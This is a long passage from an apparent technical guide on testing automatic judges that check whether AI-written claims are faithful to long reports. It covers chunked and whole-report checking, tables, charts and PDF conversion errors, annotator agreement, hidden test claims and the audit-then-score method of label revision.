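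Those drops are hard to interpret because the rewrites may not preserve the original meaning. An entailment model marked 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, but no more than about 5 percent for any other kind of rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own even if the whole rewritten summary keeps its meaning. But one of their published examples changes the claim that certain programs learn from observations of fluids to the claim that they do not, and a good metric should lower its score for that change.

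Mujahid and colleagues then widened the context by adding neighbouring sentences to each retrieved sentence. With two neighbours on each side, AlignScore's average for the court-judgment summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, but SummaC-Conv's rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. MiniCheck's higher average of 0.84 in the table apparently comes from checking against the full judgments. People wrote these summaries, so the low scores with single sentences probably reflect missing evidence more than bad summaries. Wider context did not always help. MiniCheck's average for the computer-science answers fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

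They also averaged each claim's similarity to every source sentence. A broad claim, such as "The procedure was unfair", resembles many sentences in a judgment, while "Two civilian members of the board were absent" resembles only a few. Scores fell as this average rose for the court judgments and, more weakly, for the stories. For the computer-science answers, several metrics gave broad claims higher scores, perhaps because different papers repeated the same point.

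Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the metrics are less reliable on broad claims, whose evidence is spread over many places. That is plausible, but without human verdicts they cannot rule out that the broad claims were less faithful. A builder can check this by hand-labelling some broad claims, such as "Participants did better than controls on most outcomes", and counting how often the judge gets them wrong.

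### Checking chunk by chunk

A program can cover every page by showing the judge one chunk of the report at a time. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a text into chunks of 25 sentences, with 10 sentences of overlap between neighbours. The judge compares each claim with each chunk, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. A claim counts as contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, supported if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and unsettled by the text otherwise.

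Checking a claim against each chunk of a report and merging the verdicts fails when no single chunk has all the evidence. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source restricts the extension to the free trial, another restricts it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third, further on, gives the length of the extension. With two-sentence chunks, no chunk contains all three sentences, so the merged verdict is wrongly "not settled".

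Yu and colleagues therefore add a second pass in which the judge reads the whole text. On a set of 408 answers, the second pass raised the share of faulty answers caught from 66 to 72 percent, with almost no loss of precision. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, it caught more faulty answers but also raised more false alarms, and the F1 score stayed at 0.845. Chunk size mattered more on that set. F1 was between 0.74 and 0.78 with 15 sentences per chunk and between 0.83 and 0.84 with 25.

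The merging rule also makes false contradictions more likely in long reports. A report with 4,000 sentences would produce about 270 chunks of this size. If the judge wrongly found a contradiction in one chunk out of a thousand, at random, almost a quarter of supported claims would be marked as contradicted, because one mistake decides the verdict. In practice the mistakes would not be random. For example, a chunk from the middle of the pilot chapter might give employment as 55 percent without mentioning the pilot, and the judge would mark it as contradicting the 48 percent from the main evaluation. It is safer to treat a contradiction in one chunk as a reason to reread that part of the report, with its chapter heading and the surrounding pages.

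### Giving the judge the whole report

The most direct method is to give the judge the whole report along with the claim, and ask for a verdict and the lines that justify it. The judge can then combine evidence from a table and an appendix, and a verdict of "not settled" is at least based on the full text. Many reports now fit in a single prompt. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, note that even the 780-page financial report they studied fits into a prompt of one million tokens.

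Smaller judges often accept much less text, and some programs cut off whatever does not fit. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a checker that reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks the unsupported words in an answer. They compared it with a checker limited to 8,000 tokens, using 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports. A language model had put errors into half of the answers. The documents averaged about 17,500 tokens, so the 8,000-token checker cut text from 95 percent of them. It found 6 percent of the unsupported material, while the 32,000-token checker found 55 percent.

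The checker saw only part of the document and flagged very little, so it seems to have accepted statements when it had no evidence either way. A builder who sees few errors reported for long documents should confirm that the checker received the whole text.

The longer checker is still far from reliable. It missed 45 percent of the unsupported material, and its F1 score of 0.50 implies that slightly more than half of what it flagged was supported. It was a little worse than an existing 8,000-token checker on short documents. In a separate exercise, the underlying model had trouble connecting pieces of text more than about 4,000 tokens apart, which is a few pages of a report. The checker's main advantage is speed. It takes about 63 milliseconds to process a 24,000-token text, so a company could run it on every answer before a user sees it.

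A judge can also overlook evidence that is in its prompt. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models claims and the evidence needed to judge them, surrounded by unrelated text. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and placed the evidence at 11 different positions. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer and was usually highest with the evidence at the beginning or end. When the evidence was 70 percent of the way through, Llama 3.1 70B judged 83 percent of one set of claims correctly at the shortest length but only 64 percent at 8,000 tokens. The surrounding text was a Wikipedia article about llamas. The rest of a real report should be more distracting because it discusses the same programme and people as the evidence.

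Larger and newer judge models handle long texts better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a test in which judges read a long text and chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 chose correctly about 81 percent of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The accuracy of Kev-4B, a small judge, fell from 78 to 44 percent, although the 44 percent figure comes from only nine items. GPT-5.6 still chose wrongly about one time in five, and choosing between two responses is a different task from checking a claim.

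Putting the source in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge uses it well. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it correctly passes. Guessing scores 0.5. On summaries of long documents, their judge scored 0.689 without the source and 0.700 with it.

If a report fits in the prompt, it is sensible to give a large judge model the full text and point it to relevant passages found by a search. The search helps the judge notice details such as a table in the middle of the report, and the full text lets it find evidence the search missed. If the budget covers only retrieved passages, the builder should at least check every claim labeled "not settled" against the full text.

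### Tables, notes and appendices

A number in a table means little without its row, column, unit and notes, which may be far from it. The report that Tamang and colleagues studied contains the public accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, and almost 87 percent of its lines are table rows. It gives some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so a reader who confuses the two is wrong by a factor of 100. The unit was typically 13 lines above the figure, and in one case 143.

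Cutting such a report into passages separates figures from their units. Of the 800-character passages that contained figures, 67 percent had no unit. Tamang and colleagues wrote a program that copies the relevant headings into each passage. With 2,000-character passages, it reduced the share without a unit from 18 to 0.3 percent, but 29 percent still had no financial year. Larger passages hardly helped with the year, because it appears only once for tables that run over many pages. The same problem could occur with the job-training report if a heading such as "Third-year results" appeared only on the first page of a long table.

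Similarity searches are also poor at telling apart thousands of nearly identical figures. On 51 questions about the Gujarat accounts, a model given passages from such a search answered 16 percent correctly, or 35 percent after Tamang and colleagues had tuned the search. A model that could search for words, consult the outline and read any range of lines answered 59 percent correctly. An ordinary keyword search did about as well, with no statistically significant difference. Builders should therefore add a keyword search when claims contain exact figures. It has to ignore formatting, because a literal search for "1200" will not find "1,200".

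When a claim links a number in a table to an explanation in the text, the link also needs to be checked. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of financial documents in which a number and an explanation each match the source but the link between them does not. For example, a summary of the job-training report might say, "Employment was 8 percentage points higher among participants because they received childcare support". The table supports the number, and the text may well confirm that participants received childcare support, but the evaluators wrote only that this support "may have contributed".

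Zhou and colleagues have a judge rate the number, the explanation and the link separately on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim's score is the lowest of the three ratings, *F* = min(*N*, *A*, *R*). If the ratings for the childcare claim are 1, 1 and 0.25, its score is 0.25, whereas the average would be 0.75. The minimum is appropriate because every part of a claim has to be right. Taking the maximum over passages makes sense only because one passage is sometimes enough.

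Three people rated samples of the same kinds of claims. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.63 for links, 0.52 for numbers and 0.31 for explanations. For links, the judge's ratings matched the human ratings much more closely than AlignScore or SummaC did. But the judge is given only retrieved evidence, so it may reject a correct link if the search finds the table but not the paragraph that explains it.

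Zhou and colleagues also built a summarizer that connects figures with explanations before drafting. It scored highest on their English financial reports, but it led a retrieval-based summarizer by only one or two points when both had the same example summaries to imitate.

### Figures

Some findings appear only in a chart. Suppose the job-training report has a line graph of monthly employment and no table of the underlying numbers. A judge that receives only the text cannot check the claim "The gap between the groups was widest in the sixth month" and will probably mark it as not settled.

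Several benchmarks test claims of this kind. For *MuSciClaims*, Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) manually altered supported claims from life-science papers to produce contradicted ones. Most models that could read images had F1 scores between about 0.3 and 0.5, and the best reached 0.72. The models accepted too many claims and often failed to find the right part of a figure. *SciVer* (2025) contains 3,000 claims from computer science, and checking one may require combining several paragraphs, tables and charts.

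*M2-Verify* (2026) criticizes both benchmarks for covering too few fields and adds figures with captions from a wider range. To check one of its medical claims, a model has to work out from an image and its caption where a balloon is in a patient's stomach.

Models have improved since mid-2025, but figures and tables remain difficult. In the SciClaimEval competition, the best system that judged each item separately scored only about 74 percent. *SciClaimEval* (2026) tests 11 models on the data set used in the competition.

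A model's verdict may depend on the form of the evidence as well as its content. *Format Matters* (2025) presents the same data as a table and as a chart, so any difference in a model's verdicts must come from the format. Bao and Wang gave their models the table data as text in addition to the image. A builder can do the same when the report's authors publish the numbers behind a chart. Otherwise, annotators should allow for how precisely a person can read the axis. For example, if the axis is marked in steps of 10 percentage points, a reader cannot tell whether a value is 43 or 44 percent.

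### Errors from PDF conversion

Most reports are PDF files, and a program usually converts them into text before a judge reads them. The conversion can change the evidence. In the Gujarat accounts, the program turned interest rates of 11.00 percent into 1100 by putting the decimal point in the cell below. Only 3 percent of the rows with numbers were damaged, but they were concentrated in certain tables, so a judge checking many claims about those tables would often read damaged evidence.

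Programs that extract text from a report can also drop some of it. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a clean page from which one program dropped the label "Social" and its weight of 25 percent but kept the labels around it. A judge working from that text would mark a correct claim about the weight as not settled.

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the document-software company LlamaIndex tested 44 conversion set-ups on pages with text, tables, charts and forms. The best specialized program scored 90.1 out of 100, and the best general model that read the page images directly scored 85.7. They designed the score so that one critical error, such as a wrong number, should lower any page's score by at least 10 points. They explain that older scores measure overall similarity, so a wrong digit on a long page barely changes the score. Builders therefore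 have reason to be wary of a converter that advertises 99 percent similarity.

They also test whether converters preserve strikethrough. If a converter loses it, a sentence struck out in a draft looks like part of the report.

Conversion errors are especially misleading when annotators read the PDF and the judge reads the converted text. The gold label may be correct for the PDF and the judge's verdict correct for the text, yet the benchmark counts the disagreement as the judge's mistake. Before running a judge, someone should compare a sample of converted numbers, mainly from complicated tables, with the printed pages. Even if 100 randomly chosen numbers are all correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. For the claims that matter most, every relevant table is worth checking by hand.

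### Checks that reveal missed evidence

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a judge misunderstood the evidence or never found it. To find out, a builder can run the judge twice on claims whose evidence is already known, once with only the relevant passages and once with the usual procedure. If the judge gets 92 out of 100 claims right with the passages and 70 with the usual procedure, the loss of 22 comes mainly from failing to find the evidence. Improving the search might therefore recover more of that loss than improving the judge's reasoning.

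The builder can also compare the judge's accuracy on claims whose evidence lies in different parts of the report. If the judge gets 19 out of 20 claims right when the evidence is in the summary and 11 out of 20 when it is in the appendices, and the two groups of claims are about equally hard, the judge probably needs better access to the appendices.

A builder can also test the judge by planting a fact in a copy of the report, such as "Employment among participants over 50 was 39 percent" in an appendix, and asking about it. This works even if the judge has memorized the report, but the altered copy should not replace the source report. The planted fact should resemble the text around it. When Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts among unrelated sentences, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly, even with a million characters of text. Such a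 test is too easy to show much about how well a judge can find a fact in a report full of similar employment figures.

The builder can also test the judge by changing or moving evidence already in the report. If they change the p-value for health insurance from 0.23 to 0.02 wherever it appears, the verdict on "Participants were significantly more likely than controls to have health insurance" should change from contradicted to supported. If it does not, the judge probably did not use the p-value. Moving a self-contained appendix to the front should not change any verdicts except those on claims about the report's layout. Any other change suggests that the judge has the kind of trouble with position that Bernardelle and colleagues found.

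The judge should also give the line numbers of its evidence. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before. Someone still has to compare the cited lines with the known evidence, because a model may cite only some of the evidence it needs. In a test by Banerjee and colleagues with two relevant facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact 65 percent of the time and the other only 21 percent. GPT-5 cited each of them at least 95 percent of the time.

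A verdict of "not settled" has no cited lines to check, so a person can take 50 such verdicts and look for evidence in the original PDF, searching for synonyms and using the table of contents and the list of tables. If they find evidence that settles 6 of the 50 claims, about 12 percent of the judge's "not settled" verdicts are probably wrong. They should also note where the evidence was, because several misses in the same appendix may mean that the PDF converter skipped it.

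## Getting human labels that can be trusted

A wrong gold label counts against a judge that gets the claim right. If 8 of 100 labels are wrong, a judge that makes no mistakes scores 92 percent, and one that repeats the annotators' mistakes can score higher. Programs cannot yet replace human annotators. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic methods agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other.

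### Who labels the claims and what they see

Annotators for the job-training report have to read a results table, know what a p-value of 0.23 means and apply the verdict rules. Knowledge of the field helps them find the right appendix, but it may tempt them to fill gaps in the report from memory. Ding and colleagues chose two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI. Both studied standard examples and passed a quiz on hard cases before starting. A quiz is a better check than a degree because it tests whether annotators know the benchmark's own rules.

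The annotator should see the claim, the sentence it came from, the verdict definitions and the saved version of the whole report. The annotator should not see which model wrote the claim or what verdict an automatic judge gave it. Zhou and colleagues hid both from their annotators and gave each one the claims in a different order, which keeps tiredness at the end of a session from always affecting the same claims.

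How annotators are paid can also affect their labels. Guan paid them by the hour because paying per item would have rewarded speed. An annotator paid per claim, for example, has little reason to search a third appendix before choosing "not settled".

Ding's team found that locating the evidence took the most time, so they built a tool that highlights passages likely to be relevant to the sentence being checked. Such a tool helps confirm a claim, but an annotator who reads only the highlighted text may miss a note that a figure applies only to survey respondents.

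### Recording evidence and settling disputes

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling procedure in unusual detail. Three professional annotators independently labelled each of 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They read the question and the full answer, looked through up to ten web pages, and recorded a verdict, the page's address and the passage that decided it. If the passage was in a table, they copied the heading along with the value. For a false claim, they marked the smallest group of words whose correction would make the whole claim true. In "An evaluation in two states found that 48 percent of participants had jobs", they would have marked only "two states" if the rest was correct.

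Annotators of a long report can record the page and table numbers that support each verdict. A "not settled" verdict has no passage to record, so they should list the chapters they read and the words they searched for.

Niwa and colleagues settled 98 percent of the verdicts by fixed rules. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the others found too little to decide, the final verdict was the one based on evidence. If some annotators marked the claim as supported and others as refuted, the final verdict was the majority's. Two more annotators discussed the remaining cases.

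The first rule makes sense for a long report, where one annotator may find a table that the others missed. But it can also let a careless annotator overrule two careful ones. Suppose two annotators mark "Childcare support contributed to the difference in employment" as not settled, while a third overlooks "may have" in the report's sentence and cites that sentence as support. The rule would make "supported" the gold label. Someone who has not labelled the claim should therefore read the cited passage whenever the verdicts differ.

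The annotation took 294 hours, or about three minutes per verdict, and cost about $7.50 per claim for all three annotators. Niwa and colleagues left out PDF files because checking documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. Claims about a technical report would therefore probably take longer than three minutes each to check.

As a check, two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all the labels matched for 94 percent of them. Both received the passage with each claim, so the check tested how well the annotators had read the evidence but not whether they had found all of it.

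### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree often simply because most claims in a set are supported. For example, they might agree on 88 of 100 claims when each of them calls 90 supported.

| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First annotator: not supported | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

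If both had given out their verdicts at random in these proportions, they would both have said "supported" on 81 claims (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and "not supported" on 1 (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). Chance alone would give agreement on 82. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each annotator had called half of the claims supported, the expected number of agreements by chance would be 50, and the same 88 agreements would produce a kappa of 0.76.

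The value in the example is low because the annotators mostly disagreed about which claims to reject. Of the 16 claims that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 4. Even with 88 percent overall agreement, labels like these are a poor basis for testing whether a judge can find unfaithful claims.

Kappa can also be low when agreement is much better. For *ProReviewer* (2026), two experts checked whether log entries supported the points in machine-written peer reviews. They agreed on 95 percent of the labels for papers they had both read, but kappa was only 0.66 because one label was much more common. Those two figures imply that they would have agreed on about 85 percent by chance. Builders should therefore publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa. They should also calculate kappa before the annotators discuss their disagreements, as Zhou and colleagues did with Krippendorff's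 alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two annotators and ordered ratings.

Agreement can vary with the kind of claim. In *MAPLE* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of medical trials, kappa was at least 0.93 for details that annotators could copy almost word for word from the article, such as funding. It was 0.44 for the comparison treatment, which was hard to identify in trials that combined several treatments. If annotators of the job-training report agree on percentages but not on causes, the builder probably needs a clearer rule for causal verbs.

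Two annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because both can miss the same footnote. One may also defer to the other, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In a pilot study for the benchmark described next, second annotators from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first.

### Testing experts with hidden claims

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured annotators' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among the ordinary ones. The annotators were doctoral students, each with a first-author paper in the field they checked. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

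Each expert wrote six research questions. AI systems searched the web and wrote a report on each question, and the expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers sampled about 40 sentences per report, favouring sentences that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

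About a quarter of the items were hidden claims, with roughly four unsupported claims for every supported one. The researchers chose narrow statements with citations as the supported claims, and a language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source backed them. They made the unsupported claims by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate three kinds of error that models had made in a pilot study. The last column of the table applies the same errors to the job-training report, supposing that its caseworkers credited childcare support and its employers credited the training.

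| Stage of the error | Change made by Huang and colleagues | Equivalent claim about the job-training report |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | They swapped the studies credited with two findings about antibiotic resistance. | Employers credited childcare support, and caseworkers credited the training. |
| Analysing them | One resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one per 300. | Among participants with jobs, 36 percent worked full time. |
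| Generalizing | Perseverance went from one of several factors in listening scores to the main one. | Childcare support was the main reason for the difference in employment. |

Working alone, the experts correctly classified 87 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, or 60.8 percent. Since 120 of the 143 were unsupported, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. The experts must have accepted at least 33 of the unsupported claims. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the experts agreed with 99.3 percent of the intended verdicts, so bad test items do not explain the low score.

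The result does not establish how accurate expert labels are in general. The hidden claims were mostly unsupported, whereas about 73 percent of the ordinary claims were supported, so annotators who accept too many claims would do better on the ordinary ones. The task was also harder than a faithfulness check. The experts had to compare each sentence with the wider scientific literature, where they could easily miss a contrary study, while an annotator checking a claim against one named report can read the whole report. The study is also small, with 15 test reports at three per expert, which implies only five experts.

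### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review verdicts and evidence from AI agents, in a procedure they call audit-then-score.

1. An agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons and sources.
2. Where the agent disagrees with the current label, an auditor compares its evidence with the evidence for the label, and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger.
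3. The researchers save the revised labels as a new version of the benchmark and score the agent against it.

The experts completed one round unaided and three rounds of audits, with a stronger agent in each successive audit. SmolAgents and DeepFact-Eval are programs that use a language model to search for and weigh evidence.

| Round | Experts' task | Hidden claims correct | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
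|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label claims unaided | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Audit SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Audit DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Audit DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The audits took about half as long as the first round and removed roughly three quarters of the errors on hidden claims. A builder with less money could audit only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues calculated that auditing a random half in each round would have raised accuracy to 85.3 percent, and auditing three quarters, to 89.5 percent.

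The full benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, 300 claims would take 125 hours. Checking claims against a single report should be quicker, but 25 minutes is probably a better guide for difficult claims than Niwa's three minutes.

### Whether auditors defer to the model

An auditor who finds an agent's explanation persuasive may accept it without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it.

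Huang and colleagues' figures for the first audit suggest that their experts did not simply defer to the agent. The experts kept their verdict on 19 of the 23 hidden claims where they had been right and the agent wrong. They changed their minds on 32 of the 40 where the agent had been right and they had been wrong. After the audit, they were right on 80 percent of the hidden claims, compared with 73 percent for the agent alone. Both had been wrong on another 16 claims, and all of those labels stayed wrong because an audit of disagreements cannot find a mistake that both sides share.

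The gains in later rounds are harder to interpret. The agents were getting stronger, so even experts who deferred to them completely would have improved. The experts also reviewed the same claims each time, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

Other people may be less careful than specialists checking their own field. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits and 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a correct figure. In the job-training report, such workers might notice 84 percent in place of 48 percent but accept a figure for survey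 respondents as one for all participants.

Workers who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than the others. A labelling tool should therefore make accepting a model's verdict as much work as rejecting it, for example by requiring a page number either way.

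Annotators should also give their own verdict before seeing an AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide first. Huang's experts did this in the unaided round.

Models that help revise labels may gain an advantage when researchers score them against those labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines this effect in labels that crowdworkers produced with a language model's suggestions. In *DeepFact*, experts audited two versions of DeepFact-Eval before the researchers compared it with other checkers. The version with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4 percent on the final labels, against 69.1 percent for the best of the other checkers. That checker could not dispute labels, so part of the gap may come from how the experts arrived at them. A fairer comparison would use only the hidden claims, whose answers the researchers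 fixed in advance, or let every checker submit disputes before any are scored.

### When one verdict covers a whole summary

Many benchmarks give each summary a single label, which is supposed to be "faithful" only if every sentence is. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels follow that rule. Suppose a summary of the job-training report has two faithful sentences and one that wrongly says participants did significantly better on health insurance. If each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful one scores 0, the rule uses the minimum, which is 0, so the summary fails. The mean is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression may pass it.

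Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five open models, of 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence in four benchmarks. For each summary, they calculated the minimum and the mean of a judge's verdicts and measured which correlated better with the benchmark's label. If annotators applied the strict rule and the judges were accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better.

The researchers also checked sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries the benchmark labelled faithful. They reviewed up to 25 such summaries per benchmark.

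| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The differences in correlation were mostly small. For the largest judge, the mean was 0.47 and the minimum 0.39 on HaluEval, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 on AggreFact-CNN.

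Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. If a judge wrongly flags one faithful sentence in ten, it will fail almost 60 percent of faithful summaries with eight or nine sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before the comparison became unreliable. For AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5 percent of sentences. The judges' estimated error rates were between 12 and 16 percent, but these estimates came from only 25 summaries. In the paper's text, the margins of error stay below the limit, but in its detailed table they reach 22 to 26 percent.

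The manual review is stronger evidence, since reviewers confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. However, the researchers did the review themselves and chose summaries that were likely to contain errors, so it can't be used to estimate how common wrong labels are. On AggreFact-Other, they also set aside 54 percent of a random sample of sentences as unclear or as fragments.

Averaging may not explain all the wrong labels. HaluEval treats 10,000 existing reference summaries as faithful and pairs them with 10,000 versions that contain errors, so its labels reflect how the dataset was built more than anyone's overall impression. About 60 percent of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN come from collections whose annotators marked individual errors, and other researchers later converted those marks into one label per summary. The annotators may have missed some errors.

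A second test is closer to the work of labelling claims. Zhang, Feng and Zhou took two data sets in which people had labelled single sentences, and split each sentence into about five smaller claims. The mean again fitted the human labels better for every judge. They also reviewed ten suspicious sentences from each set and confirmed errors in four from one set and five from the other. Annotators had passed a sentence that gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386, and another that called a vote unanimous when the source established only a majority.

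### A procedure for labelling claims about a report

These studies support asking annotators for a verdict on each atomic claim and combining the verdicts with a program. An annotator who must judge employment, full-time work and insurance separately cannot let two correct claims make up for a wrong one.

Every verdict needs evidence that another person can check. Huang and colleagues examined 29 SciFact claims on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the gold label, and found that the abstract did not justify the label for 12 of them. For example, SciFact labels "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true, but the abstract reported no convincing link only for common variants of the gene, and its figures for a rare variant suggested a higher risk. Readers can discover this because SciFact records its evidence. Two other benchmarks lacked such records, and many disagreements over their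 labels were hard to settle.

Hidden claims are easier to write for a single report than for a whole scientific literature, because the builder can alter a supported sentence and confirm the error by checking one page. They should include enough supported claims that an annotator cannot pass by rejecting everything, and some errors should require checking the notes or appendices. Each annotator needs to label a fair number of them, because even a score of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 74 to 98 percent.

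Models can help find mistakes in the first labels, but a person should settle each dispute. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used disagreement among models to flag about 1,000 answers in cybersecurity benchmarks. An automatic check confirmed that 24 percent of the flagged answers were wrong and 65 percent were right, so changing all of them would have introduced more errors than it fixed. The person settling a dispute should see both passages without knowing which verdict came from a model.

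Ding and colleagues had a second annotator review every label and used five models to flag possible errors, yet an outside reader still corrected dozens of mistakes in their 2,044 sentences. Builders should therefore publish the disputes as well as the labels and let readers submit new ones. An entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 48 percent of all participants had a job. |
| First verdict | Supported (employment table, chapter 4) |
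| Second verdict | Not settled (the note at the end of chapter 4 limits the figures to survey respondents) |
| Decision | Not settled, because the report gives no figure for people who did not answer |
| Change | "Supported" in version 1, "not settled" from version 2 |

Each score should be published with the version of the labels used to compute it. If the builder also keeps the models' original verdicts, a program can rescore older models whenever the labels change. Huang and colleagues plan to rely mainly on AI auditors for future updates. They plan to have experts recheck the benchmark once more than 5 percent of its verdicts have changed, because many small revisions could gradually shift the labels towards the tendencies of the models that proposed them.

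## Choosing and testing an automatic judge

A builder can test a judge against a few hundred trusted labels, then use it to check the thousands of claims that nobody has time to label. There are four main kinds of judge.

| Kind of judge | What it reads | What it returns | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | A claim and a document or passage | A score, which a threshold turns into a verdict | Very low | Accepts claims that share many words with the source, and rejects claims that need a calculation |
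| Large model with instructions | A claim, the source and the verdict rules | A verdict, usually with reasons | High | Changes its verdicts with the wording of the instructions |
| Large model with labelled examples | The same, plus summaries of the same source that people have marked up | A verdict | High, plus the annotators' time | Passes some unfaithful text, and treats true additions inconsistently |
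| Several judges together | The same as each judge alone | A vote or a weighted score | The sum of the judges' costs | Repeats mistakes that the judges share |

### Small trained models

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a judge that reads a document and one sentence and returns a score, normally between 0 and 1. The sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. To teach the judge to combine evidence from several sentences, the developers had GPT-4 write training examples that require it. For the claim "Employment was higher among participants than among controls", GPT-4 might write one sentence with the participants' rate and another with the controls' rate, and then a document containing both. That document supports the claim, but a second document without one of the sentences does not. The developers also removed single sentences from real documents and identified which claims were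 no longer supported.

The best version of MiniCheck in the paper had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very few by today's standards. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent on a test of about 13,000 claims, compared with 75.3 percent for GPT-4. Checking all the claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and 107 dollars with GPT-4.

MiniCheck gives no reasons for its verdicts, and it labels a claim unsupported whether the source contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. It can also fail when the claim and the source express the same fact differently. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which a later seven-billion-parameter version rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F.

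Newer small judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes one with a billion parameters that scored 78.1 percent on the current version of the same test, compared with 77.4 percent for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. A version of the smaller judge trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5 percent.

"Decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text, have replaced MiniCheck at the top of the public ranking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) listed five of them in November 2026, from different companies, with scores between 78.5 and 79.5 percent. The leader, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and comes from Bespoke Labs, which also made the larger MiniCheck model. The average score has therefore risen by only about two points since 2024.

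### A large model with instructions

A large general model needs no training for the task. It can apply three verdicts as easily as two, and a person can read its reasons to find out why it made a mistake.

A judge's accuracy depends on the wording of its instructions. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts with the same models. On summaries of council meetings, the open model Qwen-2.5 72B scored 68.8 percent with one prompt and 83.4 percent with another. But on a different test, Llama 3.3 70B did worse with the second prompt, scoring 58.8 percent instead of 66.6. A builder therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt.

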